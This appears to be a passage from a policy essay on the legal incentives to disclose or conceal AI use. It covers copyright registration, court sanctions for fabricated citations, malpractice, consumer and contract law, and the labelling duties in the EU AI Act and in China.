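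Ankit Sahni, an intellectual property lawyer from New Delhi, may have a stronger case. He photographed a sunset and had an app called RAGHAV redo it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. His 2021 application to register the result, *Suryast*, listed himself and RAGHAV as authors. The Office refused because the app, not Sahni, had decided how to combine the photograph with the style. Sahni sued the Office in California on 8 May 2026. He can cite *Rose Enigma*, which also began with an artist's own picture, though the Office found that Sahni's photograph was not clearly visible in the output.

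Neither case seems to have produced a ruling yet. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a list of news about Allen's case, has nothing later than the government's January 2026 filing, and IP & Media Law Updates described both suits as undecided in May. Copyhype's (2026) weekly news roundups from 30 October to 20 November mention no decision in either. Both men argue that the Office acted arbitrarily, so a win might only require it to examine individual facts more closely. Even that would lower the disclosure penalty for people who direct an AI system closely, because they could describe what they did with some hope of keeping their rights.

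Thaler and Sahni were refused registration after disclosing their use of AI, and Kashtanova was no worse off for not disclosing hers. Four cases can't show what usually happens, especially since Thaler set out to test the law and Kashtanova and Allen applied before the Office had published its guidance. Sahni's openness has also caused him trouble outside the United States. India registered *Suryast* with RAGHAV as co-author in 2020 and issued a notice of withdrawal a year later. In Canada, CIPPIC (2025), a public interest law clinic, has asked the Federal Court to strike out or correct a registration that names the AI as an author.

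### What concealment risks

The Office can cancel a registration if it learns that the applicant left out essential information, but it rarely checks for omissions. In the 2023 webinar, its officials said they were not generally reopening earlier registrations to look for undisclosed AI. The Office receives about half a million applications a year and, according to testimony by its head, Perlmutter (2026), has about 450 full-time employees for all its work. It accepted Kashtanova's first application without questioning it. It learned of the AI use in both *Zarya* and Allen's picture through publicity, so an obscure author who doesn't disclose AI use runs much less risk.

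The danger is greater in court, where a judge can disregard a registration under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an applicant who misunderstood either the facts or the law has not knowingly given false information. Someone who honestly didn't know that she had to disclose AI text can therefore keep her registration, although deliberately avoiding finding out is no defence.

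The other condition also gives an applicant who concealed AI material room to argue. Robert Kasunic, who directs registration policy at the Office, said in the webinar that disclosure only occasionally leads to refusal. If her registration were challenged, she could argue that the Office would have registered her book anyway, with a disclaimer. The Office could answer that it would have refused the application as she wrote it, as it refused Allen's.

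Even if her registration survives, she can't base an infringement claim on the paragraphs the AI wrote. Knowingly making a false statement of a material fact in an application is also a crime under section 506(e) of the Act, but the maximum fine is $2,500, which is small compared with what a successful book earns.

Opponents in a lawsuit have a motive to look for AI use, and they can find it through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. They can ask for prompts, drafts and account histories. A June 2026 order in the film studios' copyright suit against Midjourney concerned records of AI use. The risk is remote for most works, though, because nobody ever sues over them.

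### Does the rule reward hiding?

The legal scholar Jacob Noti-Victor argues that it does. His argument in *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* comes down to four premises and a prediction:

1. Copyright protects only human expression, so much AI-generated material belongs to the public from the start.
2. Producers can't make money from material that anyone may copy.
3. Admitting that AI made something can cost a producer the registration, and the Office's searchable records make the admission public.
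4. Many consumers think less of a work once they know that AI made it, even if they couldn't tell from the work itself.
5. Producers will therefore increasingly hide their use of AI.

His main example is the opening credits of Marvel's 2023 series *Secret Invasion*. The director volunteered that AI had generated the images, and the public outcry led Marvel to play down AI's role. This case supports the fourth premise, as do the experiments on trust and ratings, but the punishment came from viewers rather than the Copyright Office.

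Noti-Victor overstates the premise about money. Publishers still sell *Pride and Prejudice*, which anyone may copy. Without copyright they can't keep competitors out, but how much that matters varies widely. A studio that hopes to license a character for decades could lose a lot of money, while a magazine gets most of the value of a topical column within days. For the freelancer, her editor's reaction probably matters far more than copyright.

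Registration is also less easily lost than the third premise implies, since most applicants who disclose AI material lose only their claim to that material. Noti-Victor's conclusion still holds for many of them, because the penalty for hiding AI material is weak. Suppose an author expects to earn $20,000 by licensing her own text and $5,000 by licensing AI illustrations that she passes off as hers. Disclosure costs her the $5,000. If she hides the AI's role and the Office finds out, she may only get a narrower registration, as Kashtanova did, and lose the same $5,000. In the earlier notation, d and s are equal, so hiding pays unless discovery is certain.

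Noti-Victor would raise s through copyright misuse, a defence against infringement claims. If the court finds that the owner has claimed more than the law allows, it will not enforce even the valid part of the copyright. Noti-Victor suggests that claiming AI-generated material as human work should count as misuse. The author in the example would then risk the whole $25,000, and hiding the AI material would pay only if the chance of discovery were below 20%.

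The misuse remedy has two weaknesses. First, it depends on an opponent with enough at stake to fight the copyright claim. Copyhype reports on one such suit, in which two game companies dispute a French talent agency's claimed copyright in the AI-made "Brainrot" characters in their game. A blogger accused of copying three paragraphs would more likely delete them. Second, the remedy does least to deter the people who used AI most, whom a data collector would most want to deter. Someone whose book is entirely AI-generated has no valid copyright to forfeit, so s is still no larger than d.

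### Protecting AI-made work instead

If copyright covered AI-generated material, authors would have no copyright reason to hide it. Ryan Abbott, a law professor who represented Thaler, and Elizabeth Rothman make this case in *Disrupting Creativity*. They argue that protection would encourage people to create and share more works, and that naming the AI as author when it did the work of one would make the origin of works clearer.

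If copyright protected AI material, the author in the illustrated book example would no longer lose $5,000 by disclosing it. Some authors would still keep quiet because readers dislike AI work. Protection could also remove the Copyright Office's legal reason to ask about AI material, which is that it must exclude that material from the claim. Unless a new law required applicants to state a work's origin, they might disclose less than they do now.

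The Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that nobody had made the case for new protection for AI-generated material, whether through copyright or a separate right. Some commenters had said that protection would lead to more works, while others feared that large amounts of AI output would discourage human authors. Most EU member states also saw no need for new rights when the EU's Council surveyed them in 2024.

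More AI output would also matter to data collectors, even if its makers were more honest. If copyright protection raised the share of works made with AI from 40% to 60%, the share of their makers who disclose it would have to rise from 10% to 60% to keep contamination at 37.5%. Nobody has measured how protection would change either share.

China has moved some way towards protecting AI-generated work while still requiring a human author. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court protected an image made with the generator Stable Diffusion. It found that the user's selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments expressed his personal choices. The decision does not bind other courts, but it gives people who use AI a reason to record exactly how they used it, since their claim depends on showing what they contributed. Official guidelines in Japan also treat the content of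 the prompts and the number of attempts as relevant, whereas the US Copyright Office gives repeated attempts no weight. Records of how authors used AI would be very useful to a data collector, but authors have no reason to publish them outside a dispute.

In the United Kingdom, a 1988 statute protects computer-generated works that have no human author. The rights belong to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work, and they last 50 years from its creation. A human author's rights last for life plus 70 years, so a person still gains longer protection by claiming to have written the work. As of January 2025, no court had clearly settled how the provision applies to generative AI, and the government was consulting on its future. The UK has no official copyright register where authors could disclose their use of AI.

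### Seven thousand disclaimers

Perlmutter testified that by May 2026 the US Copyright Office had registered more than 7,000 claims in which applicants disclaimed AI material. The office receives roughly half a million applications a year, so it would have received about 1.6 million between the March 2023 guidance and her testimony. The registered claims with disclaimers equal about 0.4% of those applications. Their share of completed registrations would be somewhat higher, since not every application succeeds.

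The number has grown quickly. In June 2023 the Office knew of fewer than 100 claims involving generative AI, and in January 2025 it still reported only "hundreds" of registrations. If that meant fewer than 1,000, the Office registered at least 6,000 more in the next 16 months, equal to about 0.9% of applications in that period.

Even 0.9% is far below the roughly 79% of freelancers who told Hwang and colleagues that they used AI at work, but the two figures measure different things. Most of what people do with AI, such as checking grammar or collecting ideas, falls below the Office's threshold. Applicants may be registering work they made before chatbots existed. People with wholly AI-generated works have little reason to apply, since an honest application would fail. Others can legally avoid disclosure by registering their own version before AI changes it.

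Some applicants also misunderstand the rule. Before issuing its guidance, the Office received applications that did not disclose AI material even though the works named an AI tool in the title or acknowledgments. Those applicants were plainly not trying to hide anything. In the webinar, officials had to explain repeatedly that disclosure was not a new requirement and would not defeat the rest of a claim. They received almost 180 questions from an audience of over 1,500 people, who were presumably more interested in copyright than most.

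This is a problem for both Noti-Victor's argument and Abbott and Rothman's. An author who doesn't know that AI text lacks copyright has no copyright reason to conceal it, and won't become more honest if the law starts to protect it. Both arguments probably describe film studios and large publishers, which have lawyers, better than freelancers. Clearer instructions might help ordinary applicants more than a change in the penalty would. Perlmutter told the Senate that the Office plans to publish further guidance on disclaimers later in 2026.

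### What the register shows a data collector

A disclaimer in the copyright register is one of the few disclosures discussed so far that leave a public record. Anyone can search the register by keyword, and an entry can list the material the author claims and the material she excludes. A developer that wants human-written novels could look up each title and discard those whose entries exclude "text generated by artificial intelligence".

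However, the entries contain very little detail. The Office asks only for a "brief, general statement", and Kasunic promised applicants that they would never have to supply a spreadsheet of their AI use. Applicants need not name the system, say how much it produced or identify the passages, and the officials' own examples show that they need not even mention AI.

| What AI contributed | Must the applicant disclose it? | What the register may show |
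|---|---|---|
| Ideas and sample dialogue that the novelist did not use in her text | No | Nothing |
| Spelling corrections and a table of contents | No | Nothing |
| Six or seven pairs of rhyming lines in a children's book | Yes | "Some text generated by AI", or just a ticked box that excludes text |
| All the pictures in a chapter book | Yes | "Artwork generated by AI", or just a ticked box that excludes artwork |
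| An English translation of a Japanese memoir | Not if the author registers only the original | Nothing about the translation |

The ticked boxes are especially ambiguous because applicants use the same ones to exclude pictures that they licensed from a photographer or published years ago. A keyword search for AI will miss some disclosures, while a search for every exclusion will also return much human work. For the children's book, a collector could learn that some text is excluded from the claim, but not which dozen lines to remove.

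An entry with no exclusions implies that a person created everything of substance in the work. The applicant risks the registration and a fine if she knowingly lies, so her statement is slightly better evidence than an unsupported "I used no AI". How much better depends on how many applicants fail to disclose AI material when they should. If 0.5% of registered works contained such material, the 0.4% with disclaimers would account for most of them, and only about 0.1% of the remaining entries would contain undisclosed AI material. If the true figure were 10%, nearly 10% of the remaining entries would. The Office's figures can't show which rate is closer to the truth.

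Most writing on the web is never registered, and a crawler that copies a registered article doesn't copy its registration entry. In March 2026 the Copyright Office proposed raising registration fees, an increase that Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from March 2026* (2026) called dramatic. Higher fees would give creators of modest works another reason not to apply, so the share of writing that is registered may shrink further.

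Sometimes the Office's advice keeps AI use out of the record. For a book written in Spanish and translated by AI, Kasunic recommended registering only the Spanish text. This is sensible for the author, who gets what Kasunic called the "cleanest claim in copyright" and can still sue anyone who copies the translation. But the English edition can then circulate with no entry in the record showing that AI translated it.

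## Liability for AI errors and for hiding AI use

Copyright law lets the freelancer stay silent about AI in an article she never registers, but she can still be liable for what the article contains. If it falsely says that a local restaurant owner was convicted of fraud, the owner can sue her and the magazine for defamation, and it makes little difference whether the false claim came from her or the chatbot. If her contract forbids AI, she has broken it even if everything in the article is true. If her editor asks whether she used AI and she says no, the lie is a further wrong that may have worse consequences for her than the AI use would have had.

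Liability for harmful errors, forbidden AI use and concealment affects her incentive to disclose in different ways. Liability for an error doesn't depend on whether she used AI, so disclosing that she did won't excuse her, and it may help the restaurant owner argue that she was careless. If a contract or court bans AI, disclosing that she used it means admitting that she broke the ban. Only liability for concealment gives her a legal reason to disclose, and it applies only if she had a duty to disclose or gave a false or misleading answer.

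### Fabricated citations in court

Court filings provide the best evidence here because judges publish their reasons. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents may get cases that don't exist, or real cases that don't support the argument. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

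Many of these cases involve people representing themselves. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) analysed the database in October and found 1,492 American entries, including 885 about self-represented people and 587 about lawyers. Entries about lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The barrister Matthew Lee has collected a further set of British cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), and 64% of its entries involve people without a lawyer. Lee warns that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly.

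Robert reports that the number of cases worldwide fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI tools. The decline may not be real, because Charlotin finds many decisions well after they are issued. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025. The November 2026 figures imply about 944 decisions from before 2026, a third more than the database held then. A similar correction to the third quarter of 2026 would eliminate the decline.

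The errors are also becoming harder to spot. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) notes that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in the database involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. To catch this, a judge has to read the authority, which takes longer than the few seconds needed to find that a case doesn't exist.

Sanctions vary widely. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American lawyer entries, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. More than half of the entries therefore record neither, and many of those are warnings or orders to explain. At the other extreme, a federal judge in Oregon imposed $110,000 in fines and fees on two lawyers in December 2025, according to the ABA Journal. In June 2026 a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers, on both sides, from a dispute over legal fees and barred two of them from appearing in the district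 for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe.

### What candour is worth

The clearest statement of how courts treat concealment is *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a disciplinary order from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Two immigration lawyers relied on briefs written by law graduates who were not yet licensed. One brief cited two nonexistent cases. The government's lawyers didn't point this out, but one of the immigration lawyers noticed it while preparing for the hearing.

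The two lawyers told the court that the citations were typing errors and that they had meant to cite two real cases with similar names, but neither case supported the argument. At the hearing, one lawyer told the judges three times that AI "was not used", then conceded within minutes that it might have been. The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. For two years, every filing from their firm must include a sworn statement of whether AI was used and, if so, which tool.

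A lawyer who signs and files a false brief breaks the rules no matter who or what drafted it, and the judges stressed that they were not punishing AI use. They added that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had admitted using AI when they first tried to correct the brief.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took the same view in February. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. The lawyer first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". When asked directly, she admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments. The court didn't believe her and fined her $2,500. It said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

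A patent lawyer in Delaware fared much better by admitting his mistake. He had used an AI tool to draft a reply brief and overlooked a page that misstated his client's position on what the patent meant. When he noticed, he told the other side, and both sides told the court. In August 2026, Judge Choe-Groves declined to sanction him in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, citing his quick disclosure and acceptance of responsibility. But she noted that his brief contained no invented cases, so his error was milder than those in the other two courts.

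An Oregon case avoids that problem. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes a firm that filed two fake citations, promptly admitted it and satisfied the court with voluntary remedies. The same federal court imposed the $110,000 on lawyers whom the judge called insufficiently "forthcoming, candid or apologetic". Those lawyers had also filed far more fakes, so candour can't explain the whole difference in outcome.

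The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is a Delaware case involving three lawyers and one brief, reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge found that all three had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had taken responsibility for the errors, but he had also received the brief at the last minute, so he was arguably less to blame.

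Several courts have now said explicitly that honesty lowers the penalty, which is better evidence than any comparison between cases. The size of the reduction is unclear. In *LNU*, the suspension probably hurt the lawyers far more than the fine did.

All of these lawyers had to answer for a mistake. A lawyer who has AI draft a brief and checks every citation has no error to admit, and in most courts doesn't have to disclose the AI use. Lighter penalties for candour therefore encourage lawyers to be honest only about AI use that leads to errors.

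### Courts that ask about AI, and courts that refuse to

Some judges do ask all filers about AI use. The law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, has 145 entries that require disclosure, verification or both, and five that prohibit AI. Lawyers in Florida's two largest judicial circuits must certify whether they used AI in any way to prepare a filing, including for research, according to Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings*.

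The Fifth Circuit considered and rejected a rule that would have required lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked its output. The court received 13 comments. Many commenters argued that existing rules already required accurate filings, and the court agreed. Elrod repeats in the opinion that those rules are sufficient, but concedes that the problem of fake citations "shows no sign of abating".

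Critics also worry about how the orders affect careful lawyers. In Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, one scholar predicts that lawyers told to save every prompt will avoid AI. Paul Grimm, a retired judge, expects lawyers to make mistakes because orders differ between judges, sometimes within the same court. An honest lawyer could then breach a disclosure order by misreading it.

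Newer rules tend to require accuracy without mentioning AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's statewide rules now require filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and are cited accurately. Demir describes similar proposals in California and Texas. This approach doesn't penalize careful AI users, but it also doesn't prompt them to disclose their AI use.

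England and Wales may require lawyers to declare that they did not use AI to prepare witness statements for trial. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, proposed this in February 2026. Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* reports that other documents would need no declaration if a named lawyer took responsibility for them. In a later update, the council called existing professional duties "sufficient" for legal arguments but recorded concerns that AI might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*.

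The distinction makes sense because a judge can assess a legal argument without knowing who wrote it, but a witness statement is useful as a record of what a particular person remembers. It is human data, like a rating or a survey answer, and checking its accuracy can't replace knowing where the words came from.

### Doctors and mock juries

In medicine, a doctor's legal risk depends more on whether she accepted an AI system's advice than on whether she used AI. In an experiment published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants judged the doctor more leniently if she accepted a recommendation for standard treatment, but rejecting a recommendation for unusual treatment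 gave her no similar protection.

In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 participants read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain bleed version, about 56% sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, about 73% when an AI system had spotted the bleed, and about 50% when the AI had missed it too. Support for the patient rose similarly in the cancer version when the AI had spotted the cancer. Fewer participants sided with the patient when they were told how often the AI made mistakes.

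These figures suggest that a radiologist would want a jury to hear about the AI when it agreed with her and not when it disagreed. US courts usually don't admit out-of-court statements as evidence of what they assert, but a patient suing a doctor may use her own statements against her. If she writes "AI flagged a possible bleed, I disagree" in the patient's notes, the patient's lawyer can read it to the jury. Writing that note may improve the patient's care by prompting the next doctor to look again, but it may also cause her to lose the case.

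Leaving it out won't necessarily help, because the AI software may keep its own log. Conversations with chatbots can also become evidence. In early 2026, a federal court in New York held that a client's exchanges with a chatbot about a legal case were not privileged, according to 600 Camp's *Two "Must Study" AI Opinions* (2026).

Neither experiment tested the effect of a doctor disclosing AI use. Participants learned about the AI from the researchers, so they never judged a doctor who had volunteered or hidden that information. They also answered alone online, whereas real jurors hear both sides and deliberate. The studies show why a doctor might fear a record of AI use, but not whether jurors would judge her more favorably for disclosing it.

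### When silence deceives a customer

Consumer law covers people who buy AI-assisted work without knowing it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. An illustrator who sells "hand-painted" portraits made with an image generator clearly meets this test. A magazine that prints the freelancer's article without comment is a harder case, because it has made no claim about how she wrote it. A regulator would have to show that readers took her byline to mean she wrote the words herself, and that this mattered to their decision to pay.

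The survey of imagined readers and writers found that readers disagree about when they expect disclosure, so it would be difficult to prove that they expected it for lightly assisted work. Laws that require AI labels avoid this difficulty by imposing a duty to disclose directly.

The FTC has a more specific rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024. It bans businesses from writing, selling or buying reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product, and it explicitly covers AI-generated ones. Penalties for knowing violations can exceed $50,000 per violation. The rule concerns whether the customer and the experience are real, so a diner who has ChatGPT write her review of a restaurant where she ate does not break it.

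That review contaminates the data of anyone collecting reviews to learn how customers write. A website could comply fully with the rule and still supply thousands of reviews worded by a chatbot.

By the end of 2025, the FTC was less willing to hold an AI company responsible for what its users might do, but it was still willing to pursue businesses over deceptive reviews. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed reviews from very little input, and barred the company from offering that service. In December 2025 the agency set the order aside, having concluded that its complaint had not shown a violation. The same month it warned ten companies that they might be breaking the review rule.

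### Promises to publishers and insurers

Contracts can create a duty that consumer law leaves uncertain. Book contracts have long required authors to warrant, or formally promise, that a book is their own original work, and to compensate the publisher if it isn't. Some publishers now also require a promise about AI, partly because they can't enforce copyright in passages that a machine wrote. Companies that hire people to rate AI answers require similar promises from them.

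A warranty makes hiding AI use much riskier. Suppose an author's contract pays a $30,000 advance and lets the publisher reclaim it if she used AI without permission. If she asks before signing, she may lose the deal or only have to rewrite a chapter. If she signs without disclosing her AI use, she risks having to repay the whole advance and perhaps the publisher's costs, but only if someone can prove she used AI.

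An author may also not know whether her warranty is true. In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the American release of the horror novel *Shy Girl* after accusations that it contained AI-generated text. The author denied using AI and said that someone she had hired to edit an earlier, self-published edition had done so. The lawyers in *LNU* offered a similar defence about their brief writers, and the court replied that the person who signs is responsible. An author who signs a strict warranty is likewise responsible if it turns out to be false, even if she didn't lie.

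Insurance exclusions can make admitting AI use much more expensive. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which removes cover for claims arising from actual or alleged use of AI.

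Suppose a client loses his claim because his law firm filed a brief with invented cases, he sues the firm for $200,000, and the firm's insurance policy contains such an exclusion. The Ninth Circuit expects the lawyers to say at once that AI caused the errors. Admitting this could reduce a sanction of a few thousand dollars, but it could also give the insurer grounds to refuse to pay the $200,000. A frightened partner might deny using AI, though this would protect the firm only if the client never alleged it, because the exclusion also covers allegations.

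Before selling a policy, insurers can also ask whether a firm uses AI. As in court, the firm then has to answer, and both lying and telling the truth can hurt it. If it says yes, it may pay more or get less cover. If it falsely says no, the insurer may later be able to cancel the policy.

### Would heavier sanctions produce honesty?

Punishing concealment more severely can make people disclose AI use only if they know about it. In *LNU*, the lawyers said that their firm banned AI and that they hadn't suspected its use. The court rejected this as an excuse for their flat denials, since a lawyer who isn't sure should say so. But when a lawyer doesn't know whether AI was used, the threat of a harsher penalty can at most make her ask her staff.

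A penalty also deters her only if she expects someone to find out. Fake citations are unusual because a reader can detect them by looking them up, yet the opposing lawyers in *LNU* missed them. A well-checked brief written with AI contains no such evidence. If the chance of exposure is one in 1,000, even the $110,000 imposed in Oregon has an expected cost of only $110.

The consequences of admitting AI use must then be milder than those of getting caught. Courts have done fairly well at this by not punishing AI use itself and by promising leniency to those who confess. But insurers and clients don't have to be lenient, and raising court sanctions does not reduce the penalties they impose for disclosure.

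There is little evidence so far that harsher penalties have reduced fake citations. Cases multiplied through 2025 and early 2026 even as courts publicised larger penalties, though the number of lawyers using AI presumably grew as well. Cases may now be falling, but Charlotin attributes this to better software. Lawyers can also respond to the threat of penalties by checking citations more carefully, which makes their filings more accurate but doesn't disclose their use of AI.

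Finally, the punishment has to spare people who did nothing wrong. A Mississippi judge ordered a lawyer to pay more than $20,000 over filings that contained invented cases, although the judge was only "highly suspicious" that the lawyer had used AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025). The suspicion did not need to be proved, because lawyers are responsible for invented cases in their filings whatever produced them. A lawyer wrongly accused of such an error can show that the citations are accurate, but a novelist accused because her prose sounds like a chatbot's has no comparable evidence to offer.

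Heavier sanctions can backfire when a writer has not used AI. In the earlier example, declaring AI use cost a writer $400, while the 2% risk of a false accusation cost an innocent writer only $60 on average. If the penalty for concealment rises tenfold, to $30,000, that risk costs her $600 on average, so she is better off paying $400 to falsely declare that she used AI. Such false declarations increase the number of disclosures but make them less reliable.

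Heavier sanctions are therefore most likely to help where concealment is easy to prove and false accusations are easy to rebut, as with a lie to a judge about invented cases. Elsewhere, reducing what people lose by answering honestly looks more promising than punishing false answers more heavily.

### Who gets to read the disclosure

Most disclosures prompted by liability stay private. A freelancer tells her editor that she used AI, a radiologist notes it in a patient's file, and a firm reports it when its insurer asks. Parties to a lawsuit may have to disclose prompts and drafts, but they often settle before anyone reads these in open court.

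Court filings are the main exception. The Ninth Circuit ordered one firm to name the AI tool used in each new filing, in sworn statements, for two years, and the certifications in Florida's two largest circuits cover far more lawyers. Someone collecting legal writing could use these to separate AI-assisted filings from the rest. Charlotin's database is also public, but it covers only AI use that went wrong, and 466 of its 587 entries for American lawyers list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

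The newer rules will add even less. Anyone who files a brief under Florida's statewide rule will state that its citations exist, but a data collector won't be able to tell from that statement who wrote the rest of the brief.

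## Laws that require AI content to be labelled

A labelling duty applies to everyone in its scope before any harm occurs, whereas courts mostly ask about AI after something has gone wrong, and contracts bind only the people who sign them. The duty's effect depends on whether it falls on the company that provides the AI system, the person who publishes the content, or the platform that carries it. It also depends on whether the label is a notice for readers or a mark that only software can find, and whether the law covers text or only pictures, video and sound.

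If the law requires the freelancer to print "written with AI" under her article, she faces the disclosure penalty and may be tempted to leave the line out. A hidden mark that the chatbot's maker must put in the draft is there whether or not she is honest. A data collector would prefer the mark, provided it lasts and the collector can read it.

### What the EU now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who supply an AI system under their own name, from deployers, who use one professionally.

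| Clause | Who must act | What they must do | Main exceptions, apart from law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of systems that people interact with | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | When it is obvious |
| 50(2) | Providers of generative systems | Put a machine-readable mark on text, images, audio and video, and make the output detectable | Standard editing, and changes that leave the substance alone |
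| 50(3) | Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Tell the people exposed to it | None |
| 50(4), deepfakes | Deployers | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | A lighter notice for plainly artistic, satirical or fictional works |
| 50(4), text | Deployers who publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the text | Text under human review or editorial control, for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

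Article 50(5) adds that all this information must be clear, accessible and available by the time of first exposure.

People who use AI for purely private purposes are not deployers, so a hobby blogger does not have to give notice. The freelancer's position is less simple because she works professionally. The European Commission treats a company as the deployer when freelancers operate an AI system on its behalf and under its control, but not when it commissions work and leaves the use of AI to others. Her magazine did not know she used a chatbot, so she is probably the deployer.

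According to the Commission, the marking duty does not cover source code (including comments that form part of it), single words, image captions or messages that only machines read. Developers looking for code written by people can therefore expect little help from Article 50. The duty does apply to open-source systems, as *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) points out.

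Most of these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed other parts of the AI Act but, as the law firm Cobalt explains, did not change that date. It gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, so both old and new systems must now mark their output. The remaining date is 2 February 2027, which the law firm Paul, Weiss gives for making different companies' watermark detectors work together.

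FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, notes that content published before the duties began needs no label. The law therefore does not help identify the almost four years of chatbot text already on the web by then.

Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in June 2026. The code generally asks providers to combine several kinds of mark, according to Faegre Drinker. By 18 November, the Commission listed 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the part for providers. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Anthropic have signed. Midjourney and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list, but Article 50 binds any provider that offers its system in the EU, whether or not it signs.

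### When an editor's approval removes the label

The exemption for reviewed text applies only if the text has gone through "a process of human review or editorial control" (the Act's wording, as quoted by Pinsent Masons) and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Lawyers who have read the Commission's guidelines warn clients that the review must be substantive. Stephenson Harwood adds that any material change AI makes after the editor signs off cancels the exemption, and Barnes & Thornburg advises that the review must be documented.

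Suppose a local news site has AI write a 600-word report on the council's budget. An editor opens it and clicks "approve" one minute later. Reading the report at a normal speed takes two or three minutes, so she can't have read it all, let alone checked the figures. Under the Commission's interpretation, the site should label the report.

This would be difficult to enforce. The guidelines aren't binding, and readers can't tell how long the editor spent on the article. A regulator would have to suspect the article and ask for the site's records, which may show only that somebody approved it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but it would do little to deter a site that doesn't expect a regulator to ask for its records.

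Suppose the editor spends half an hour on the report, checks each figure against the council's documents, finds no mistakes and publishes it unchanged. The site does not have to label the report, even though an AI system wrote every word.

That result is reasonable for readers, who mainly need the budget figures to be right and someone to take responsibility if they aren't, much as a judge needs a lawyer to take responsibility for her citations. But the collector who wants human writing gets 600 words of AI text in either case, and carefully edited news is likely to be the kind of text a collector wants most.

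The exemption lets publishers cheaply avoid labelling a report by having an editor review it. If the editor earns $40 an hour, a half-hour review costs the site $20. Whenever a label would lose the site more than $20 in revenue from readers, the site does better to pay for the review and leave the label off. Article 50 may therefore lead to a lot of human review and very few labels.

Even perfect compliance would then do little to help data collectors avoid AI text. If 40% of the articles in a pool contain AI-generated material and 90% of those are exempt, 37.5% of the unlabelled articles would still contain AI text after publishers labelled the rest. The duty also covers only text on matters of public interest, which Stephenson Harwood says include politics, health, justice and scientific developments open to public debate. Most novels, product descriptions and restaurant reviews fall outside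 it.

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health to include a notice that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person. A clinic can omit both if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't cover messages about bills and appointments. The bodies that license clinics and doctors enforce it.

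A nurse can properly read a two-line reply in ten seconds, so quick approval is less troubling here than at the news site. The statute doesn't define how closely she must review a longer reply. A researcher who later collects these messages to study how nurses write to patients will find the chatbot's sentences under the nurses' names, with no notice to distinguish them from sentences the nurses wrote.

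### China and California's other law

China's labelling measures have no exemption for text that a person has reviewed. Since 1 September 2025, AI services there have had to put visible labels on many kinds of generated text, images, audio and video, and a second label in the file's metadata (information stored alongside the content). People who post AI content online must declare it, so the news site's budget report would need a declaration however long the editor spent reviewing it.

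Chinese platforms have to check content for the embedded label and, if they find it, tell users that the content is AI-generated. If they don't find it but the uploader has declared AI use, they mark the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated content. Data collectors can use these three categories to judge how strong the evidence of AI use is, which they couldn't do with a plain "AI" label.

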